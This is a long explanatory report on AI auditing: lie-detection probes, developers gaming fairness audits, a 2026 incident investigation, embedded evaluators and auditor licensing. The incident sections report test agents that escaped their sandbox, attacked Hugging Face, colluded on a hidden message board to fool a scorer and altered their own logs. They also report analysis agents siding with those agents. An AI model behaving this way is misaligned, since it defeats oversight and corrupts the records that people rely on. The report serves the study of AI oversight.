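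Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. In one, a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question from a user who had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it picked a wrong option in reply to such a user. In a third, it claimed a character trait opposite to the one it normally claims.

With all the hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the unfamiliar ones. On the wrong options, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing.

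More data and more access did not solve this. For probes with access to hidden layers, raising the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 improved their score on familiar lies but slightly lowered their average score on unfamiliar ones. On the wrong options, the probes for Llama and Mistral did better with word probabilities alone than with word probabilities and every hidden layer.

The researchers suggest that the probes had learned something specific to their training examples, perhaps traces of the hidden instruction to deceive. A probe that recognises the instruction will do well when somebody has told the model to lie and badly when the model lies for another reason. This would explain why, on Llama, the scores fell least for lies about character traits, where hidden instructions can also tell the model to lie.

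This matters for safety audits because people worry most about lies that nobody asked the model to tell. Auditors have few confirmed examples of such lies to train a probe on. If they tested a lie detector only on staged lies like those in its training data, they could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.99 even if the detector failed on the lies that the model tells without being asked.

Even a detector that scored 0.99 could produce mostly false alarms if lies were rare. It might catch 95% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. About half the replies in the experiment were lies. If only 100 of 10,000 were, the detector would flag 95 lies and 495 honest replies, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong.

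Goyal and colleagues hope their curves will help auditors and companies negotiate. A company that won't open its model could offer more data or computing power instead. That could be a good trade for measuring a fairness gap, as long as the auditor has some independent check on the answers. The study gives no reason to accept it for detecting unfamiliar lies, since even the probes with the most access and data did badly, though a better method might do more with the same resources.

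### Developers who manipulate an audit

According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. It then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, so the regulators saw fewer scam advertisements than they otherwise would have. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce a calculation of how easily a company can cheat when it can see the auditor's queries.

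Suppose the auditor tolerates a fairness gap up to some limit, and the company's true gap is larger. Changing one answer moves one group's average, and it moves the smaller group's average most. The company therefore has to change at least

(true gap − permitted gap) × number of queries about the smaller group

With 400 queries split equally between two groups, a company that is 1 percentage point over the limit has to change only two answers, and one that is 5 points over has to change ten.

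The auditor can include some queries to which it already knows the model's real answer, perhaps because ordinary users have collected it. If the company changes *m* of *n* answers, and each of the auditor's *k* check queries goes unrecognised with probability *q*, then

chance of catching the company = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

With two changed answers out of 400, five check queries and *q* = 0.8, the chance is about 2%. Fifty check queries would raise it to only 18%.

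Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from a company which of its answers the auditor checks. The company answers, say, 2,000 queries and commits to its answers. The auditor then reads 400 of them using a cryptographic method that conceals which ones. To be confident of passing, the company has to make all 2,000 answers look fair. In calculations on three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching a cheat. The chance stayed very low for one dataset in which the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases.

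The gain may be smaller in practice. The proof gives a number of changed answers that would be enough for the company to pass, but a company that took more risk could change fewer. If the company uses a fairer model for the entire audit, the method helps only to the extent that the check queries expose the difference.

A company can also comply during the audit and change its model afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) considered a company that must keep the answers it gave the auditor, in case the auditor asks again, but can change all the others. They proved that if the company's type of model can fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing queries protects the auditor better than random sampling. With such a model, the answer about one person doesn't limit the possible answers about anyone else.

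For example, suppose an auditor asks a model about 100 people in each of two groups of 5,000 and finds no gap in acceptance rates. The company could then change the model to accept everyone else in one group and reject everyone else in the other. This would create a gap of 98 percentage points without changing any answer the auditor had seen. An auditor who only repeated the old queries would also miss a more realistic, moderate gap. Large modern models come close to the flexibility that the proof assumes, and the researchers conclude that regulators should get more than black-box access.

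*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) deals with fairwashing, in which a company makes its model look fair only while someone is auditing it. As a defence, it proposes comparing the model's official answers with answers from a second source that the auditor trusts, even if the two don't correspond perfectly. O'Neil's historical records could be that second source if they came from users or a regulator instead of the company.

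Even an auditor with the training data and code can miss some kinds of manipulation. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes hard manipulation, in which the developer edits the model's parameters directly, from soft manipulation, in which the developer trains many models and presents the one that looks best. A black-box auditor can't detect hard manipulation, but one with the training data and code can, because the code would reveal the manual change. That auditor would still miss soft manipulation, because retraining the chosen model from the same code and data gives the same result.

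Companies have good reasons to train many models and keep the best, so they can easily describe soft manipulation as ordinary "model search". The paper suggests preregistration as a safeguard, together with an audit of the code and data. Before seeing the results, the developer would record how it planned to choose a model, and the auditor could then compare the choice with the plan. The auditor's work, or at least the record it depends on, therefore has to begin before the developer has a finished model.

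## The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation and the evaluators who followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, about a week after the attack, that its agents were responsible, and admitted this publicly the next day.

OpenAI then invited an outside investigation by METR, which had tested OpenAI's models before release since 2023, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The audit-washing risk was that an outside report on part of the incident would make all of it look investigated. A clean pass was impossible because everyone already knew that something had gone badly wrong.

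### Three people, six days and seven questions

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They planned to stay for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

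They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything except tests?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were their main actions, in order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal what they did?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the hacking test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

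OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The others resemble questions in an outline METR had already published for such investigations. But the agreement left out three topics from that outline: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs.

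OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their evidence came from its last week. OpenAI had disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and that agents continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either activity.

Within these limits OpenAI was fairly generous. It supplied the messages the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their work, including their unedited reasoning. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but several times OpenAI gave them more data when they asked.

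The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the test with one thing changed, for example by giving the agents only tasks they could solve, and had to infer causes from the records.

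### What the investigators added

The investigators' 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI covered more of the story and disclosed the most embarrassing fact about the company, that its monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test. On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected.

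The outsiders described the agents' behaviour in much more detail. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

The report also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Press accounts had mostly described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers, but the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answer to any task. They believed that the scorer would read their logs and reject answers they had obtained improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

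This is worse for testers than theft would have been. A model that steals answers gets an undeserved score, but a tester can catch the theft by reading the log. Here, hundreds of agents had worked together for days to make the log look as if they had done nothing wrong.

Some agents succeeded, on a small scale, in making the record show something other than what they did. This happened in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases the investigators found were obvious experiments. Auditors usually worry that a company will alter its evidence, but here the AI agents under investigation had altered some of it. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

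Forlini noticed that OpenAI's account omitted the prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues do describe the instructions. These clearly told each agent to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail, so the agents had not misread a vague request. However, many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and the investigators thought this drove them to look for ways to cheat.

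### Checking evidence that OpenAI had chosen

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Agents that stayed out of the attack were less likely to be in this sample, so the investigators could use it to study how the attack unfolded but not to estimate what share of the agents joined.

The investigators noted this kind of limitation in their early drafts. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule. They came from every agent that a search could connect to the main message board during the week of the attack.

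To check whether this set was nearly complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. If OpenAI had left out agents that wrote a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 should have been untraceable. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. They also found small gaps in many transcripts, which left them with only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

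This was a good way to test developer-supplied evidence, and the investigators in most of the earlier cases did nothing like it. But OpenAI also supplied the messages, so the check could not have revealed a missing message if its author's transcript was missing too. OpenAI stated that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had.

### AI agents as investigators

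Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words. Three people reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about eleven years to read them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's later complaint that the investigating agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

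In one example from Wijk and colleagues, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An automated search for falsified records missed several that the investigators found in other ways, so 96 is a minimum. Estimates of the share of agents that had wanted to tamper with their records ranged from 20% to about 50%, depending on how strictly the AI applied the definition.

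The analysis agents also tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis agent might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

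The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they admit they might not have noticed if it had. This is a serious weakness in an investigation of whether AI agents collude. A model from another company would have been less likely to share the agents' sympathies, though OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's system read its logs. With a few more weeks, the investigators could also have read more of the important passages themselves.

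Using AI to read the evidence is much less of a problem for some findings than for others. The number of messages on the board doesn't depend on anyone's sympathies, and a person can check a quotation. Judgements about what the agents generally intended rely more on summaries that nobody fully checked.

### Who was to blame for the gaps

OpenAI allowed the investigators to describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues state on the first page that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

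OpenAI cut some information about how the main model was trained and used. It also limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. The private version had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts. Readers of the public report can see where something is missing and roughly what it was.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They stand by their conclusions, but disclose that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by thinking about their working relationship with OpenAI and about whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

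Critics blamed OpenAI's terms for the investigation's limits. They usually complained that OpenAI had let too few people investigate too narrow a subject in too little time, and then took credit for an independent investigation. Some also stressed that METR and Redwood would need OpenAI's goodwill to take part in the next one. These critics preferred the approach of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes and does not need an airline's invitation to do so.

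In OpenAI's defense, it twice extended the visit and supplied better data when the investigators asked. Wijk and colleagues praise its staff as forthcoming and call the exercise an excellent precedent. Restricting access to the main model may also have been a sensible precaution after such an attack.

The critics are still right about the scope. The public most needed to know whether OpenAI would notice the next incident, but the investigators could not assess its monitoring or its repairs. They also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. Readers had only the company's word on the monitoring and repairs, and an outside report published the same day could easily have hidden that.

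The investigation was substantive within the seven questions it covered. The investigators reported alarming behaviour, corrected a popular misunderstanding and explained where their evidence was weak. Citing their report as a review of OpenAI's safety practices is misleading, because they did not audit those practices.

### The summer pilot

Meanwhile, METR and Redwood each sent another researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring in a pilot that ran from 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, to 11 August. The public did not learn the results until October. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff or others accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued computers never left the building.

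The evaluators found flaws in the monitoring system and described them to OpenAI in a 61-page report. On 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended, METR and Redwood published a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards on its products, but the evaluators had not verified this. They had also assessed the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

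OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the October summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed nothing, a few technical terms or the worst finding, whereas readers of the August report know that OpenAI withheld information about how it trained the main model.

Keeping the details private makes sense because AI models learn from public text, and a precise description of what a monitoring system misses could help later models, as well as human attackers, evade it. But the evaluators could have told the public that OpenAI had cut something, or how serious they thought the flaws were, without helping anyone exploit them. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

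The pilot was a substantive audit because the evaluators found real faults and OpenAI acted on them. The public benefited much less from it than OpenAI did, as with an internal review.

### The September pledges

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let embedded evaluators into the company and called on governments to require other companies to do the same.

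Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for slowing down AI development. As a first step, he proposes that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

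Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears*.

These promises go well beyond the summer's arrangements, under which evaluators had six days and a list of seven questions. But "employee-like" could mean the access of a senior safety researcher or that of a new recruit, and neither man had yet said what evaluators could publish in practice. Krywko notes that Amodei reserved the right to redact sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though not findings that were merely unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, thought this reservation alone was enough to defeat the aim of safety.

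The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had since become more open.

### What Anthropic has put in place

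On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

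According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it is withholding the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. The METR team works separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

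Only METR has this level of access. CNA describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Anthropic could truthfully advertise that several independent organisations evaluate it, even though one of them, SecureBio, needs its approval to publish any faults it finds.

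METR's terms, as described, come close to what Amodei promised. They give outsiders broad access, a choice of subject and a way to object in public. But the description comes largely from Anthropic, and the redaction clause will be tested only when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic would rather keep private. Anthropic's redactions in METR's November study suggest that even narrow redaction categories can cover a lot, though that study must have begun before the October announcement.

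Six people is also a very small team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. He has seen security auditors find real faults in the areas they had time to reach and leave the rest unexamined. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands. Six people cannot come close to matching the roles at a leading AI company. They can still focus on the most important subjects, so it matters a great deal that they are free to choose them.

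In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, confirmed that the work had begun.

### The four agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces much of their terms on his blog, thezvi. Each organisation has its own subject:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of monitoring, depends on further agreement about its scope.
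- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Both sides intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

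Apollo's subject is the most clearly defined. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Claims this specific can be clearly rejected. Goodfire's work is useful but hardly an audit, since it has no stated criterion and is mainly meant to help the company's engineers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

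#### Who chooses the people and the materials

OpenAI offers the assessors model versions from different stages of training, source code, data, monitoring systems and documents. But each assessor gets only what OpenAI has agreed is necessary for its subject. Apollo's access covers particular claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible or would create a security risk, or to protect intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

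OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, writes that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

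A company can make an audit less likely to find a problem this way without meaning to. Suppose that five of 200 employees know about a problem, and the company picks 20 employees for interviews at random. The chance that at least one of the 20 knows about it is about 41%. If the company knows who the five are and leaves them out, the chance is zero, and the assessors may not be able to tell whether the omission was deliberate. If employees could approach the assessors freely, the assessors would be much less likely to miss the problem in either case.

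#### What Apollo may say about withheld evidence

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions. It can't ask for them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can check those conclusions.

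The rule is stricter for information from conversations, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

Suppose an employee mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo has the monitor's records for that period, it can check the claim and publish it. If the period falls outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI, and if OpenAI refuses, readers will learn only that Apollo heard something it could not use. The rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a true statement that only its own records could prove.

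These terms are still a clear improvement on the summer pilot. As the table shows, an outsider reading Apollo's reports should be able to see where the gaps are.

| | Hugging Face investigation | Summer pilot | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Three | Two | Six | Six |
| Time | Six days | Three weeks | Four months | Pledged as ongoing |
| Contact with staff | Nine researchers, on request | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI authorises | Company encourages staff to share |
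| What the company can redact | Anything not public | Sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence | Narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Can evaluators reveal redactions? | Yes, in agreed wording | No | Yes, and explain their effect | Yes, and dispute them |

Terms for the other three assessors differ. Transluce, for example, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

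### How far OpenAI fell short of its pledge

The November agreements fall short of the standard Altman accepted in September in three ways. They are temporary, with assessments lasting from six weeks to four months. They give assessors far less access than an employee has. And as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job Amodei gave embedded evaluators.

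Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. Employees, she said, tell evaluators what they are missing. She also objected that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Internal messages matter to an auditor because people write them before anyone decides what to tell outsiders.

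OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, who now accuse it of retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the promise an "awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that just before he left, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more. All three have a grievance, but they also saw the negotiations or the earlier investigation from the inside. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. He worries that the dismissals, justified or not, will make the remaining staff afraid to talk to assessors.

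Some of the assessors had asked for more than they got. On 8 November Apollo Research published a post on the "persistent, deep access" that evaluators would need to verify its four claims. Eight days later it accepted a four-month pilot. In October METR had called for private interviews with staff and openness about limits on access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one it proposed.

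#### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI says it wants to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. AI companies reasonably fear that evaluators could carry proprietary information to competitors, since the same few organisations evaluate several of them. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that the problem is hard to solve because the information companies most want to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. For instance, how a company trained a model is both a valuable secret and a likely explanation for the model's misbehaviour.

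Security is a separate concern, because an evaluator with an employee's access to source code and unreleased models could leak them, or a hacker could get in through the evaluator's account. Company computers and supervised rooms reduce this danger without limiting what an evaluator can learn. Banning evaluators from speaking freely to employees does much less for security, because employees already know who is allowed to hear what.

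A lawsuit probably gives OpenAI another reason to be careful. California sued the company in the week of the announcement over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents involving a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A candid outside report could become evidence in court, much as a published impact ratio could help someone sue an employer in New York.

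The company told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It also presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

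Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy the Accord, but not Altman's pledge. He is glad OpenAI signed them voluntarily, and thinks it chose credible partners and valuable subjects. This seems the fairest judgement so far. METR's work on the largest training run and Apollo's four claims could both expose serious faults. Calling the arrangement "employee-like access", as Altman did, would be audit-washing. OpenAI's announcement, to its credit, avoided that phrase, but the one it used, "deep access", is vague enough to give many readers the same impression.

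### Evaluators who grow too close

Giving evaluators everything the critics ask for would create a different problem. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to Friday staff drinks become part of the company, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

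Yet Chiodo also says that auditors most need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Both points are probably right. Talking to people helps an evaluator work out where to look, but it also makes publishing the findings more awkward.

A company can reduce the risk without cutting evaluators off from its staff. Krell points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners who rotate, so no examiner has to stay long enough to make close friends. Anthropic says its evaluators must hold no stake in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Someone outside the company could also review the evaluators' conclusions, but they would have to see the confidential evidence.

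Evaluators' need for future access may be a greater danger than friendship, though. The three Hugging Face investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, yet they still weighed their relationship with the company when they edited their report. They had a practical reason to do so, because a company that dislikes one report can refuse to allow another. Rotating staff would not solve this problem, because the organisation would still depend on being invited back.

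A legal right of access would help more. Amodei now lists embedded evaluators among five elements he wants in AI safety legislation. If the law required companies to admit them, a company could no longer end an evaluation by withdrawing consent. Someone would still have to decide who chooses the evaluators and who pays them.

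## Proposals to license, accredit and pay AI auditors

In most of the cases so far, the audited company chose its auditor and often paid for the work. In 2026, legislators, AI companies and audit firms proposed rules on who may audit AI, and a few people proposed changing who pays. The most ambitious plan would create a new kind of licensed body, the independent verification organisation (IVO).

### Independent verification organisations

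Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version of the plan in 2023. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, now argues for a similar one. It has four parts:

1. The government sets the safety outcomes that AI developers must achieve.
2. It licenses private IVOs, which work out how to test for those outcomes.
3. A developer that chooses to take part has an IVO certify it, and in return gets some protection from lawsuits.
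4. An IVO can lose its licence if the developers it certifies miss the outcomes.

Freedman wants politicians to make the "coercive choices" and technical bodies to establish the facts, so that politics doesn't distort them. Other supporters stress the need to adapt quickly. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, would rather license verifiers than write detailed technical standards into law, because AI capabilities and good practice keep changing. New York City's hiring law supports his argument, because its rules still include the median calculation that researchers criticised.

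Because this plan ties protection from lawsuits to certification, a weak certificate could deprive an injured person of compensation as well as mislead people. California's SB 813 originally included such a link, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025), but the legislature removed it. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

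Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, calls the separation of facts from politics fanciful. He points out that vaccines are safe but still became a political issue. Eastland gives his view some support in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reporting that Trump administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to assess AI models because of their ideological leanings. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". An official with that view could refuse a licence to a competent evaluator or grant one to a lenient firm.

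### How a seller can shop for a pass

Scholl's main objection is about money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. If an agency's analyst thought a package didn't deserve AAA, the safest grade, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. The ratings stopped matching the risks, even though the agencies had government certification, as IVOs would.

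An AI developer could do the same by trying several auditors and publishing only a pass. This produces false assurance even if every auditor is honest and skilled. If each auditor independently catches a faulty system with probability *s*, and the developer can try *k* of them, then

chance that a faulty system gets at least one pass = 1 − *s*^*k*

If each auditor has a sensitivity of 90%, a faulty system has a 10% chance of passing one auditor and a 41% chance of passing at least one of five. If every developer in the earlier example of 1,000 systems could try five such auditors, the chance that a system with a pass was faulty would rise from about 4% to about 15%. The calculation exaggerates the problem if all the auditors use the same tests, because they would tend to miss the same faults.

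A public register of every audit that a developer starts, including those it abandons, would expose developers that switch auditors to get a better result. It would do less about auditors that relax their standards in advance to keep clients, because then no developer has to switch. Auditors know that a client can leave, and they can see strict auditors lose contracts that lenient ones would keep.

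Scholl argues that this was rational for the rating agencies. An agency that refused a bank's business lost market share at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. He also cites the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, who faced a fine of $745,000. Even if a fine of that size were certain, it would not stop a firm from protecting a client worth $5 million a year. Auditors sometimes suffer more from damage to their reputation, as Arthur Andersen did when it lost its customers after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited. But Scholl adds that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms, because so few are left.

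He thinks the AI market may be worse than others because many buyers don't want a strict auditor. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code because they would lose the building in a fire. Someone buying an AI system may bear little of the harm it could do to strangers, and may see light oversight as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features. This argument is convincing for catastrophic risks but less so for ordinary faults, because a hospital that buys diagnostic software has good reasons to want them found.

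### The FRONTIER Act

The bill in Congress closest to Freedman's plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Unlike Freedman's plan, it would be compulsory for the developers it covers. The bill went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Fathom supports it as a first federal framework for independent verification.

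The bill would require two kinds of audit. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its published safety framework. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, and report at least every six months.

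The IVO's question is much more useful to the public, because a company can comply perfectly with goals it set for itself, as Google's privacy assessments showed. But the IVO's question is also harder to answer. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% would expect a loss of $10 billion and pass the model, while one that puts it at 10% would expect a loss of $100 billion and fail it. Careful experts could easily disagree by that much, and the developer could hire the more optimistic ones.

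The bill does address Scholl's objection. A new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would run the scheme, would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report faults. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, so a lenient IVO might lose its licence before a disaster.

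These powers only work if someone uses them, and New York's enforcement department rarely used its own. The Under Secretary might also hesitate to close an IVO if only two or three had licences, for the same reason that governments protect large accounting firms.

Victims could do little to fill the gap by suing, because a licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it had assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of that. Immunity would protect IVOs from damages that few audit firms could pay, since the bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But it would also give them less financial reason to be careful.

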